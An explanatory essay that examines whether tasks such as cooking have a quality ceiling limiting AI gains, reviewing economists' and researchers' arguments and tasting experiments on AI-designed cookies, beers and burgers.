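# Whether tasks such as cooking have a ceiling, and what that implies for the shape of AI progress

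## The argument, and what is meant by a ceiling

Many practical tasks may have a ceiling, a best result that no agent could beat, however skilled. Several economists and computer scientists have suggested that skilled people already work close to the ceiling in much of what they do, and that artificial intelligence (AI) can therefore improve those tasks by only modest percentages. Their forecast is hard to reconcile with AI developers' common habit of extrapolating from computing, where performance has doubled and prices have halved on a regular schedule for decades. Cooking is a good test case because it is skilled work, people have practised it for a very long time, and everyone has some idea of how good the results can get.

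*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), uses food as one of several illustrations. It divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which for food are the cook and the recipe. AI might well write better recipes, but Kording and Marinescu know of none that "dramatically improve the enjoyment we get out of food". They make this claim in a single sentence, hedged with "as far as we know", and cite no study of taste or cuisine for it. Their other illustrations also describe limits on what intelligence can add. Smarter controllers can raise a car factory's output and cut its scrap, but the machines can only move so fast. Better triage helps a clinic only until it reaches the number of patients its staff can physically treat.

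Kording and Marinescu call the general idea behind these cases intelligence saturation. An effector, a term they borrow from robotics and neuroscience, is anything physical that acts on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence reduces the waste in how someone uses an effector. Once there is no waste left, more intelligence doesn't help until somebody adds effectors. Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence about people. In one study, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise among the top three per cent of earners. Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well in life but were far from uniformly successful, and Terman had turned away two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. However, pay is a poor measure of how well anyone performs a task, and both studies stay within the human range, so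 they are only weak evidence about what a machine well outside that range could do.

On his blog, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith makes a version of the point about choosing a meal. He imagines talking to the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman on mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person on where to get lunch or which films are best. Smith expects AI to overtake Tao at mathematics, but thinks it may never get much better than thoughtful, eloquent people at picking a lunch place or recommending a film, possibly because nobody could. His reason is that a reasoner can extract from data only the information the data contain, and people can measure only so much of the world. He says that we do not yet know. The example is weak because Tao has spent his life on mathematics and presumably not on restaurants, so his ordinary opinions about lunch reflect his specialisation.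 A good food critic would be a fairer comparison.

Smith also reproduces posts from March 2026 by François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum, rather than a quantity that can increase forever. He compares adding intelligence to "making the ball rounder", not to making a tower taller, because further work hardly shows once the ball is nearly a sphere. He adds that smart individuals are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will have other advantages (speed, unlimited working memory, perfect recall), though he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

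That claim is about intelligence in general, not just cooking, and Towell attacks it for its generality in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell takes Chollet's ratio to be the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that it can apply to new situations. He replies that a system can be the best at this only relative to some class of problems. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no algorithm is optimal across all possible problems, and argues that evolution fitted human minds to the problems our ancestors met. He also argues that a notebook doesn't make up for a small working memory, because a person who writes down 500 variables can still relate only about seven of them at a time. The theorem proves little here by itself, because it covers all possible problems, including patternless ones that nobody will need to solve. Towell's example of AlphaFold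 is stronger evidence. This AI system predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, a problem that biologists with supercomputers had worked on for decades.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest claim about tasks, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology", like electricity. They think relatively few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess, where human limitations matter so much that AI has far surpassed people. In many other areas, they think, chance leaves an irreducible error (error that remains however good the predictor is), and people already perform close to that limit. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest. They hold AI to a demanding standard, the performance of trained people, particularly in teams and with simple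 automated tools. They admit that their prediction is not yet precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for small human failings such as impatience.

### The four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. Assembled from their statements, it has four premises:

1. The task has an upper limit.
2. Skilled people are near that limit.
3. What AI adds is quality above the human level.
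4. Gains in single tasks add up to the overall curve of AI progress.

From these it follows that AI will improve the world's tasks by modest percentages, and that anyone who expects exponential growth is mistaken.

Premise 1 settles little alone. Every task probably has some limit, but if the limit were a thousand times above the best human performance, exponential growth could continue for a long time before anyone noticed the limit. Premise 2 puts the limit low enough to matter. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because people who ask whether AI can cook better than a chef have usually assumed it already. They compare the best machine dish with the best human dish, and leave out what each costs and how many people get to eat it. Premise 4 extends the argument from cooking to the economy, and it could fail even if every task had a low ceiling, for instance if AI made new tasks possible.

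The writers would not all accept every premise. Smith takes premises 1 and 2 seriously for some tasks but rejects premise 3, and most of his post is about how AI could raise productivity enormously without being much smarter than a person. Kording and Marinescu base their case on the fixed supply of physical inputs, and hardly at all on the skill of existing cooks. They also assume that AI will keep getting cheaper very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They expect slow economic change mainly because firms and institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and that reason would still hold if most ceilings turned out to be high.

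### Where ceilings come from

Some tasks have a ceiling because they can be done perfectly. Two careful tic-tac-toe players draw every game, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. Some practical tasks come close to this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) mentions software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters.

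A task can also have a ceiling because its outcome is unpredictable. Weather simulations are useful for several days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the historical averages for the place. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who studied how chaos limits prediction, contrast this kind of task with tic-tac-toe. A task may leave little room to improve on people because it is so easy that they do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The ceiling on an easy task is obvious because there is almost nothing to correct. When people make many mistakes on a hard task, establishing a ceiling means showing that the mistakes are unavoidable, which usually takes a theory of the process and not just a record of human failure.

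Physics supplies other limits. Water in an open pan at sea level boils at about 100 °C, and no cook, however brilliant, can make it hotter by thinking, so potatoes take about as long for a genius as for anyone else. (A pressure cooker changes the answer, but it also changes the task as described.)

The judge can also set a ceiling. If diners cannot taste the difference between two stocks, or can but do not care, the cook gains nothing by making the better one. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, discusses a stricter version in which human judgement is the standard of correctness. A sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so it is hard to see how a machine could understand it better than readers do. Content moderation is similar when the right answer is defined as the majority vote of paid raters or the considered view of a senior employee.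 The eater's enjoyment is likewise the measure of food, but an eater can recognise an excellent dish without knowing how to make one. A human judge therefore limits the score a dish can get, though that does not show that any human cook is near the limit.

The last source of a ceiling is a shortage of something other than intelligence. AI could produce superb teaching materials, but in Kording and Marinescu's example a teacher must still deliver them in a classroom where children are able to learn. They cite the pandemic, when school districts that taught virtually had significantly worse results. This shows that the physical part of schooling matters, but not that better materials would soon stop helping, which the argument depends on. Money can also move this kind of bottleneck, unlike the boiling point of water. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge this when they describe saturation as holding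 "for given effectors". Hiring more teachers or building more kitchens would make extra intelligence useful again.

### Measuring headroom

Two formulas make the argument easier to handle. Let C be the ceiling, H the best human performance and A the performance of the AI system, all on the same scale, with higher numbers better. Then

headroom = (C − H) / H

share of the gap closed = (A − H) / (C − H)

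Suppose a panel of tasters scores dishes from 0 to 100. The best human cook gets 90, the best possible dish would get 99, and an AI system's dish gets 96. Headroom is 9/90, or 10%. The system has closed 6/9 of the gap, about 67%. Its gain over the best cook is 6/90, or 6.7%, which is the product of the other two figures. This holds generally:

(A − H) / H = headroom × share of the gap closed

The ceiling argument is that a system can't close more than the whole gap, so its gain over the best human can't exceed the headroom. If a system starts level with the best cook, at 90, and its developers remove half of the remaining gap every year, it scores 94.5, 96.75 and 97.9 in the first three years, with yearly improvements of 5%, 2.4% and 1.2%. If the ceiling is instead 900 on an open-ended scale and the best cook still scores 90, the headroom is 900%, and a system that closes the same two thirds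 of the gap scores 630, seven times the human result. So the share of the gap closed can be the same for a task with little headroom and a task with a lot.

C is nearly always an estimate, since nobody knows how good the best possible dinner would be. The headroom figure also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Subtracting 50 points from every score in the first example raises the headroom from 10% to 22.5%, although the dishes are the same and the share of the gap closed stays at 67%. Even a small percentage may be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues note that where AI systems compete directly, as they might in trading or law, the developer of the best one can earn a disproportionate reward for a slight lead.

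H is slippery too. The best human at a task could be one champion or a well-organised crowd. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of "superhuman" according to the comparison. He measures an answer by its squared distance from the truth, averaged over many questions, and asks whether the machine's error is at or below one of these:

| Grade | Human error to match or beat |
|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the individual people's errors |
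| Medium | The error of the people's averaged answer |
| Strong | The error of the best single person |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever does best on each separate question |

The first two rows can be far apart. Suppose two cooks guess that a roast needs 90 and 120 minutes, and it needs 100. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The average of their guesses is 105 minutes, which has a squared error of 25. A machine with a squared error of 50 would beat the typical cook, and even the better of the two, but lose to the pair's average. Narayanan and Kapoor use teams of trained people with tools as their standard, which sets H high and makes the headroom small. That standard is reasonable for asking whether AI could overpower human institutions, but less so for asking how much AI could improve dinner, because such teams cook hardly any dinners.

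### Task ceilings and system ceilings

A task ceiling applies to every agent. A system ceiling is the best result that one kind of AI system or training method can reach, and it may be far below the task ceiling. When a capability curve (a plot of AI performance against time, computing power or spending) goes flat, we can't tell from the curve alone which ceiling the system has hit.

Cunningham found five ways, in a formal model, that a system can outperform the people it imitates. This matters because language models learn largely by predicting what people write, which might seem to imply a low system ceiling, with a system that copies cooks cooking at best like them. One way is by reducing noise. People answer inconsistently, and a model that reliably gives the average answer avoids their random errors, as with the roast. Another way depends on specialisation. People mostly write about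 what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs.

The next mechanism, interpolation, can yield answers that no individual has. In Cunningham's model, each answer is a sum of weighted features, and different people have learned different weights. Suppose one baker knows that a longer rise improves a loaf's score from 6 to 7, and another knows that a hotter oven improves it from 6 to 8. Nobody has tried both changes, but a model trained on both bakers' records can predict that together they would give a score of 7 + 8 − 6 = 9. The prediction is right only if the effects add, and in baking they may not.

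A machine may also bring better prior assumptions to the same data. Cunningham imagines a model trained on centuries of astronomical observations containing a cycle no astronomer has noticed. The model would repeat the astronomers' theory if asked where Venus will be in June, but it might give the true position if asked to continue a log of observations. He knew of no clear real example. His last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but cannot state. A model that learns to predict those judgements can search for the output that would score highest, and so produce things its judges could recognise but not make. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he warns that the human writers may not have been trying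 to produce what the raters rewarded.

He argues that noise reduction and specialisation are enough for the weak, medium and strong grades of performance, but that super-strong performance needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

Imitation can also leave a model worse than the people it copies. If they record only part of what they have seen, the model has less information than they had. This is an obvious worry for recipes, which leave out much of what a cook does by feel. If people write freely about things they do not understand, the model blends good answers with bad. And in a task with many steps, a small error can lead the model into a situation that none of its examples covered, where it makes a larger error.

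These are all facts about a training method. Programs that learned games by playing against themselves did not imitate anybody, because they could use the rules to determine whether they had won. Changing the training method can therefore raise the system ceiling without moving the task ceiling, so a recipe-writing model that has stopped improving is poor evidence about how good food can get. Test scores can also mislead. In 2023, Cunningham found little clear evidence of superhuman performance, but he pointed out that many tests treated human answers as the truth. If the people who label a photograph miss the dog in it, a program that finds the dog is marked wrong.

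### Better in what respect

So far "better" has mostly meant higher quality, as premise 3 requires. Performance has at least four other dimensions: reliability, speed, cost and scale. A restaurant could improve without making its best dish any better, by spoiling fewer plates, serving them sooner, charging less or feeding more people. Each dimension has its own ceiling, so a task may have almost no room for improvement in one and a great deal in another.

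Narayanan and Kapoor describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably, and call it a major obstacle to AI agents that automate real-world tasks. They accept that machines are faster than people, but consider speed irrelevant in most areas because few jobs call for very fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where a job does call for them, as in the control of a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest. This answers the worry that fast machines will take over from slow people, but it does not show that speed has no economic value. A cook who could make the same meal in a tenth of the time would change the restaurant business without improving the food.

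Smith's case against premise 3 rests mainly on scale. Birth rates fix the number of human minds, whereas a company that wants more machine intelligence can build another data centre and run more copies. His second argument is about know-how. The German firm Zeiss makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors using countless small tricks spread among its employees, and no one person could write them all down. An AI system with enough sensors on a factory floor might collect and improve such tricks quickly, and Smith thinks this would require the capacity to handle data more than great intelligence. Third, he suggests that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. He considers human language an example. If physics or economics contains more of them, AI could open up sciences that people have never been able to practise. This third suggestion is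 by far the most speculative, whereas copying software, which the first argument relies on, is already routine.

Kording and Marinescu, who expect the returns to intelligence to level off, report that the price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, halves roughly every six months. Pilz and colleagues give an example in which quality stays the same while cost falls. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. A graph of accuracy over those four years would be flat, even though the cost of training to that accuracy fell about two-hundredfold.

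## How much better can cooking get?

Premise 2, that skilled people are already near the limit, seems plausible for a craft as old as cooking. In the last decade researchers have begun testing this by using algorithms to alter cookies, beer and burgers and having people taste the results. Most of these experiments measured pleasure, but a meal can also be more consistent, safer, more nourishing, better suited to the person eating it, quicker to make, cheaper or less wasteful. Some of these qualities have much more room for improvement than others.

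### Pleasure

The eater limits how much pleasure food can give, because the tongue and nose can tell only so many things apart and appetite fades during a meal. Experiments can't directly measure how much better cooking can get, but they can show how much a recipe improves when an algorithm searches for a better one.

In 2017 Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, described how a team at Google tuned a chocolate chip cookie. Bayesian optimisation suits problems in which each trial is expensive and there are only a few things to adjust. For the cookies it went as follows:

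1. The team listed the ingredients that could vary (salt, sugar, vanilla, chocolate chips, and later orange extract and cayenne pepper) and gave each a range wide enough to cover several recipes from the internet.
2. Bakers made a first set of recipes scattered across those ranges, and tasters scored them.
3. A program fitted a statistical model to the scores. For every possible recipe, the model gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty.
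4. The program proposed the recipe with the largest expected improvement, and the bakers made it.
5. The new scores went into the model, and the cycle started again.

Step 4 favours recipes that might turn out very well over recipes that are reliably decent. Suppose the best cookie so far scores 5.1. The model predicts 5.0 for one new recipe, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4.8 for another, with a standard deviation of 1. The program tries the second because its expected improvement is about 0.27 points, compared with 0.01 for the first. Its predicted score is lower, but it has a real chance of beating 5.1 by a wide margin.

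The team went through 144 recipes. For the first 90, in Pittsburgh, about 31 employees returned forms at each tasting, comparing the new cookies with a control cookie. The other 54 appeared among the lunchtime desserts at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and a typical one drew about 56 ratings on a seven-point scale. There the best recipe averaged 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent". (The highest of 54 noisy averages probably flatters the cookie a little.)

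Kochanski and colleagues compared the model's best recipe with recipes picked at random from the same ranges. It scored 1.6 standard deviations above the random average in the last Pittsburgh round and 1.8 in California, which puts it in roughly the top 5%. But random recipes are a weak baseline. Some contained far too much cayenne, and the team suspected that these awful cookies had dragged the Pittsburgh average down. In an earlier round, when the only flavourings were vanilla and orange, the advantage was just 0.9 standard deviations, perhaps because it is hard to make a bad chocolate chip cookie with those. Nobody compared the result with a top pastry chef's cookie, so the experiment shows that the search worked but not how much better cookies could get.

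The recipes are better evidence about a ceiling. Pittsburgh's best-rated cookie had 108 grams of sugar to 167 grams of flour. The model's predicted optimum for the same city had 262 grams of sugar for the same amount of flour and cayenne. Either the scores were too noisy to locate the peak, or the peak is so broad that more than doubling the sugar hardly matters. The team came to a similar view during the work. When one round seemed to be converging, they stopped refining the recipe and widened the list of ingredients, because they expected a new spice to help more than further refinement.

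Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers, collected 180,000 online reviews of them, and trained models to predict each beer's average review score from its chemistry. The best model accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores among beers left out of training. The team then added a mixture of the compounds that mattered most to the predictions to a blond beer, raising each to about the 95th percentile for blond beers. Trained tasters significantly preferred the altered beer. A similar mixture without alcohol improved a non-alcoholic beer. The panels had 20 or 13 members, so a significant result required at least 15 of 20 or 11 of 13 tasters to prefer the same beer.

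The tasters' preference was clear, but the experiment began with poorly rated beers and raised their flavour compounds to levels that other breweries already reach, so these beers were only catching up. The model could not have found the ceiling, because it predicts that drinkers' appreciation stays level however much of a compound the brewer adds. In fact, enough ethyl acetate makes beer smell of nail polish. Commercial brewers rarely let a flavour get that strong, so the data contained almost no examples of excess.

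AI recipes used to lose blind tastings. In 2022 the food site Tasty baked one chocolate cake from a professional food writer's recipe and another from a recipe by GPT-3, an early language model, and the writer's cake won, according to Sify's *Food for thought*. Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, had a better result with a system built for the purpose. They trained a diffusion model on 2,216 burger recipes from the website Food.com. Such a model learns to undo random scrambling of its examples and can then turn pure noise into new ones. They generated a million recipes, discarded those too similar to existing burgers, and chose the remaining recipe that the model had produced most often, on the theory that popular combinations taste good. A chef wrote the cooking instructions, other chefs cooked, and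 101 people in a San Francisco restaurant rated five AI burgers and a Big Mac without knowing which was which.

The best AI burger averaged 5.7 for overall liking on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 for the Big Mac. That is 7.5% higher and closes about 24% of the gap to the top of the scale. The difference is statistically significant but small, at roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation. The AI burger's advantage was in flavour, and diners were much more likely to call it smoky and meaty. Texture scores did not differ significantly.

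The Big Mac is hardly the best burger that people can make. Tasting Table's *Would You Eat An AI-Designed Fast Food Burger?* cites a 2026 poll in which McDonald's came fifth among Americans' favourites for burgers, and suggests that comparing against a Big Mac may have favoured the AI's recipes. According to *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (2026), which draws on the same survey, the chefs cooked every burger in the restaurant's kitchen except the Big Mac, so freshness may account for part of the gap. We would expect a small gain over a middling burger if burgers had a low ceiling. We would also expect one from a system that picks the most typical of its unusual recipes, and so never searches for a dish that no cook would have thought of.

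The reasons diners give are better evidence for a ceiling. Tac and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, served six plant-based burgers to 101 people and worked out which descriptions went with higher or lower scores. Other things being equal, diners who called a burger tough scored its texture 1.33 points lower. Flavour scores were 1.07 points lower for an off-flavour, 1.05 lower for a weird aftertaste and 1.12 higher for a good aftertaste. Texture scores were 1.08 points higher for a burger that held together. Several of these qualities are faults, and once a cook has removed a fault, the burger can't improve any further in that way. The analysis covers only the qualities these burgers had, so it can't rule out some pleasure that none of them offered.

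The number of possible recipes is one reason to expect undiscovered pleasures. Tac and colleagues worked with 146 ingredients, which allow more than 10⁴³ combinations even before counting different quantities, and cooks have tried almost none of them. But many of these recipes may taste alike. Two of the bean burgers, from separate surveys, had the same ingredients in different quantities, and diners described them in nearly the same terms. Most untried combinations are presumably either unpleasant or hard to tell from something familiar.

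The burger models also leave out the cooking. They choose ingredients and weights and know nothing of heat, timing or technique, and an experiment with boiled eggs shows how much that can matter. The white of an egg sets best at around 85 °C and the yolk at around 65 °C. Twelve minutes in boiling water turns the yolk solid, and an hour at 65 °C leaves the white runny. In 2025 Di Lorenzo, Romano and colleagues, in *Periodic cooking of eggs*, proposed moving the egg between boiling water and water at 30 °C every two minutes, for 32 minutes. The white heats up and cools down with each move. Heat takes longer to reach the centre, so the yolk settles near the average of the two baths, at about 67 °C. They modelled the cooking with a simple equation:

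dX/dt = A · e^(−E/RT) · (1 − X)

X is the degree of cooking (0 is raw, 1 is fully done), T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E are constants that differ between white and yolk. The exponential term makes the rate rise steeply with temperature, so nearly all of the white's cooking happens in the hot spells. In the simulation, both parts end up fully done.

The real eggs came out much as the simulation predicted, with a white like a soft-boiled egg's and a yolk like one from an hour at 65 °C. PBS's *Scientists just cracked the perfect boiled egg* reports that the tasting panel had eight people. They described the eggs' texture and taste but did not rate how much they liked them, so nobody knows how large the improvement is, or whether most people would call it one. Still, the result counts slightly against premise 2. Boiling an egg is about as simple and as old as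 cooking gets, and chefs had long wanted this combination of textures but could get it only by cooking the white and yolk separately. People found the new method with a heat simulation and no AI, which suggests that they still had room to improve even this kind of cooking.

### What a liking score can register

Food researchers commonly measure pleasure on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". The scale stops at 9, so if a dish averages 7.5, the best one imaginable can score only 20% higher. A taster who gave some excellent bread a 9 can't give a higher score to the best meal of her life. In practice, the highest average a dish can reach is below 9, because some people never choose the top score.

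The seven-point scales in the cookie and burger experiments have the same flaw. For the best AI burger to average 5.7, at least a third of the diners must have given it a 6 or a 7, so they could have raised their scores by at most one point. In Mountain View, the top mark meant "Nearly the best chocolate chip cookie I've ever had", so each score also depended on the cookies that person had eaten before. If every bakery in California doubled the quality of its cookies, people's standards would rise too, and the average score might not change. Flat scores over the years would therefore be poor evidence that food had stopped improving.

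Asking people to choose between two dishes avoids some of this. A preference share, the percentage who choose the new dish over the old one, doesn't depend on how people use the numbers on a form. It also has a maximum, 100%, but once nearly everybody prefers B to A, researchers can test C against B. They could continue for as long as cooks kept finding improvements that people notice. However, a preference share doesn't show the size of each improvement. If one soup is slightly too salty, 95% of people may prefer the other while hardly caring which they get. Similarly, at least three quarters of the beer tasters favoured the altered beer, but we don't know by how much.

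Willingness to pay comes closer to measuring the size of an improvement, and it has no fixed maximum. Researchers could let people taste two burgers blind and then bid real money for a full portion of each. Bids of $12 and $13 would indicate a small improvement. If somebody invented a dish that was ten times as good, the bids could reflect that, up to the limit of what the bidders can afford. But a rich person with a mild preference may outbid a poor person with a strong one. The cookie, beer and burger experiments collected ratings and choices but no bids, so they can't rule out large gains in pleasure, though nothing in their results suggests any.

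Restaurant prices are a poor measure of how much better one meal is than another, because they reflect more than the quality of the food. A $400 dinner at a celebrated restaurant also pays for a large staff, rare ingredients, an expensive address, a table that few people can get and a story to tell afterwards. The dinner need not be twenty times as good as a $20 one next door, so the price gap doesn't show that ordinary cooking is far below its ceiling.

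The beer study gives a rough idea of how weakly price and taste can be related. A beer's price had a rank correlation of 0.49 with its online review score, but only 0.19 with its score from a trained panel tasting blind. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Schreurs and colleagues conclude that price affects what reviewers think of a beer when they know what they are drinking. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from noise in the panel's scores, which would weaken any correlation. The best model explained only 9% of the variation in the panel's overall scores, compared with 67% for the online reviews.

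People who go back to the expensive restaurant with their own money must find the whole evening worth at least $380 more to them than dinner next door, so it is hard to argue that ordinary evenings out are within a few per cent of the best ones. To learn how much of the difference comes from the cooking, someone would have to serve both dinners in the same plain room without telling the diners which was which.

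### Consistency and safety

Consistency reaches its limit when every plate is as good as the kitchen's best. Some kitchens are much further from that limit than others. If a restaurant's dish scores 90 when it goes right and 50 the one time in five it goes wrong, its average is 82. A machine that removed all the failures would raise the average to 90, a gain of about 10%, without improving the recipe. A home cook who averages 60 would gain 50% by learning to match the restaurant's good plates.

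This matters for premise 2, which concerns skilled people. Ordinary cooks make most dinners, and the gap between them and a good chef is larger than any gain above the human level found in the tasting experiments. Food companies have spent decades closing that gap by standardising. McDonald's sells the Big Mac in more than 100 countries, and a large part of its appeal is that customers know what they will get. AI could bring some of the same reliability to home cooking by watching the pan and warning the cook before the onions burn. That would be valuable, and it wouldn't require AI to have better taste than a chef.

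Safety has an absolute limit, reached when no meal makes anyone ill. Contaminated food still sickens a great many people every year, although we have long known how to prevent most of this illness. Usually somebody fails to apply that knowledge, by undercooking the chicken or leaving the rice out overnight. A machine that took these precautions every time could help here too, but current AI advice can also do harm. In Gilbert's *Stirring Up Trouble*, Stacy Bevan, a dietetics specialist at Utah State University, describes AI systems that listed unsuitable foods for people on diabetic or renal diets, and even gave recipes with ingredients that were not food. She adds that such advice can look good to inexperienced people. An experienced cook would spot the errors, so the advice could most easily hurt the inexperienced cooks who have the most to gain from an automatic adviser.

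Google's food service insisted on the right to veto or edit the program's recipes before customers ate them. The chefs made most of their edits early on and later trusted the suggestions, including the odd ones. This is a reasonable way to introduce an algorithm into a kitchen, but it requires a chef to review the recipes.

### Nutrition and the cost to the environment

Nutrition has a limit because a body needs only so much of each nutrient, and more is useless or harmful. Current practice is far from that limit. Tac and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people have diets that don't meet their basic needs. Their experiment also shows how much healthier a familiar dish can be. On the Healthy Eating Index, a scale of up to 100 that compares food with American dietary guidelines, a Big Mac gets 34 and a bean burger from their model gets 63. Diners, however, gave the bean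 burger 3.8 for overall liking, a point and a half below the Big Mac, and many called it bland, dry and earthy.

The difficulty is making nutritious food that people want to eat. Finding nutritious food is a much older and easier problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked out the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements, and a computer can now repeat that kind of calculation instantly, but the resulting diet may not taste good. For many of the billion people with poor diets, the obstacle is presumably money, and a clever recipe does little to change that.

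There is a similar trade-off between taste and environmental damage, with larger numbers. In the first burger survey, a mushroom burger had about one fifteenth of the Big Mac's environmental impact, measured by a score that combines land use, water use, water pollution and greenhouse gases. It averaged 4.8 for overall liking, half a point less than the Big Mac. After adding 469 plant-based recipes to the training data, Tac and Kuhl produced a new mushroom burger that averaged 5.3, the same as the Big Mac. Its impact was higher than the first mushroom burger's but still less than a third of the Big Mac's. The five other burgers in that test, made of beans, chickpeas, lentils or oats, did little environmental damage and scored between 3.1 and 4.6. The Big Mac's score came from the earlier survey, so no diner compared it directly with the new burger. A chef had also adjusted the model's quantities.

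This changes what premise 2 has to claim. Cooks may be close to the best possible burger when they can use any ingredient, but not when it must also be healthy or kind to the climate, since people enjoy beef burgers more than most substitutes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (2026) describes a survey of over 2,500 consumers that compared plant-based products with animal ones in 14 categories. Only a few plant-based categories, including chicken fillets, nuggets and burgers, matched the animal product. In the others, the substitute still gives less pleasure than the meat or dairy version, which is better evidence of room for improvement than any available for food in general.

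It is less certain how much of this improvement AI can deliver. Most of the environmental gain comes from replacing beef with mushrooms, which doesn't require AI. Neither survey included a mushroom burger that a chef had designed without the model, so they can't show whether the model improved on what a good vegetarian cook would have made.

### The individual eater

An average score doesn't show how much people's tastes differ. Suppose half of a cookie's eaters give it a 6 with cayenne and a 4 without, and the other half do the reverse. A baker who sells everyone the same version gets an average of 5. A baker who gives each half its favourite gets a 6, a 20% improvement without a new recipe. This kind of gain reaches its limit when everyone gets their own favourite, and nobody can find those favourites by searching for the recipe with the best average.

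The Google tasters disagreed about cayenne, and Kochanski and colleagues concede that optimising for the average was a limitation. According to the final models, the ideal Pittsburgh cookie has a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne and 262 grams of sugar, while the ideal Californian one has almost no cayenne and 90 grams of sugar. The paper suggests that a company, or even a middle-sized bakery, could have its own cookie. Its evidence for regional taste is weaker than those figures make it look, because the Californian bakers chilled the dough overnight and served people picking up dessert at lunch, while the Pittsburgh tasters had volunteered for an experiment. The Pittsburgh cookie that tasters rated best also had less sugar than its Californian counterpart, unlike the models' ideal.

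The burger ratings also varied widely. The bean burger averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a fair number of people must have liked it. Some of that spread only reflects how people use the scale, since two diners who like a burger equally may rate it 5 and 6. But if even half of it is real disagreement, matching dishes to people would produce larger gains than the 0.4 points by which the best AI recipe beat the Big Mac.

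People already get part of this benefit without AI. Restaurants have menus, families know who hates mushrooms, and anyone can add chilli sauce. The remaining gain is a closer fit than a menu provides, such as a dinner that suits a particular person's taste, allergies, medicines and budget all at once. Tac and colleagues had their model write separate burger recipes for an active 15-year-old boy and a 70-year-old woman with different dietary needs, but nobody cooked or tasted them. Diners may also need persuading. In the experiment that *Would You Trust an AI Chef?* reports, people trusted AI recipes as much as traditional ones for standard dishes but less for innovative ones, where a machine would have the most to add.

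### Time, money and waste

The labour in a meal could fall close to zero. A potato still takes time to boil, but nobody has to stand next to it. A household that spends an hour a day on cooking and cleaning up could in principle save nearly all of those 365 hours a year. Ready meals, dishwashers and restaurants already save many households part of that time, without making the food better and often while making it slightly worse.

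Premise 3 leaves out this dimension, which is also where the physical work of cooking limits improvement. In *Intelligence saturation*, his plain-language account of the idea, Kording writes, "You can't cook a meal with algorithms." The food experiments support him surprisingly well, since neither saved the kitchen any work. Google's optimiser could propose a new cookie whenever anyone asked, but people had to make it. The three bakeries could make about 2,400 cookies a day between them, limited mainly by the effort of scooping the dough, and the bakers scooped more than a hundred thousand cookies by hand in total. In the burger study, a program designed the food, one chef worked out how to cook it, and several others cooked it.

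A reader replied to Kording that the whole argument depends on robots. If robots are held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, and their arms and motors are already good enough, then better AI would speed up physical work too and remove the bottleneck in cooking. The reader is right that this is the central question. Kitchens are a severe test of whether better AI is enough, because they are full of soft, wet, slippery and irregular things, which have always been harder for robots to handle than car doors. A machine that only fries or only stirs is much easier to build than one that can take over from a home cook, who also washes the lettuce, debones the fish and notices that the milk has gone off.

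If robots do manage it, the labour they save will also affect quality. Cooking an egg in alternating baths gives an unusual result, but it takes 32 minutes and somebody must move the egg every two minutes. Few people will do that on a weekday when six minutes of boiling gives a perfectly good egg. A cheap device that moved the egg would make the better result as easy as the ordinary one. The same goes for overnight stocks, hand-made pasta and most of what separates a fine restaurant from a home kitchen, which are missing from the average dinner because they take too much work. Free labour could therefore raise the quality of everyday food substantially even if the best food in the world never improved.

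Money has a firmer limit. Suppose a restaurant meal costs $20, made up of $6 for ingredients, $7 for wages and $7 for rent, energy and everything else. If a machine did all the work at no cost, the price would fall to $13, a cut of 35%. After that, no amount of further progress in cooking machines would make any difference, and the remaining savings would have to come from farming, property or power. For someone who can't afford to eat out, 35% is a large change, but it happens once. (What such savings would add to national income depends on how much people spend on cooking in the first place.)

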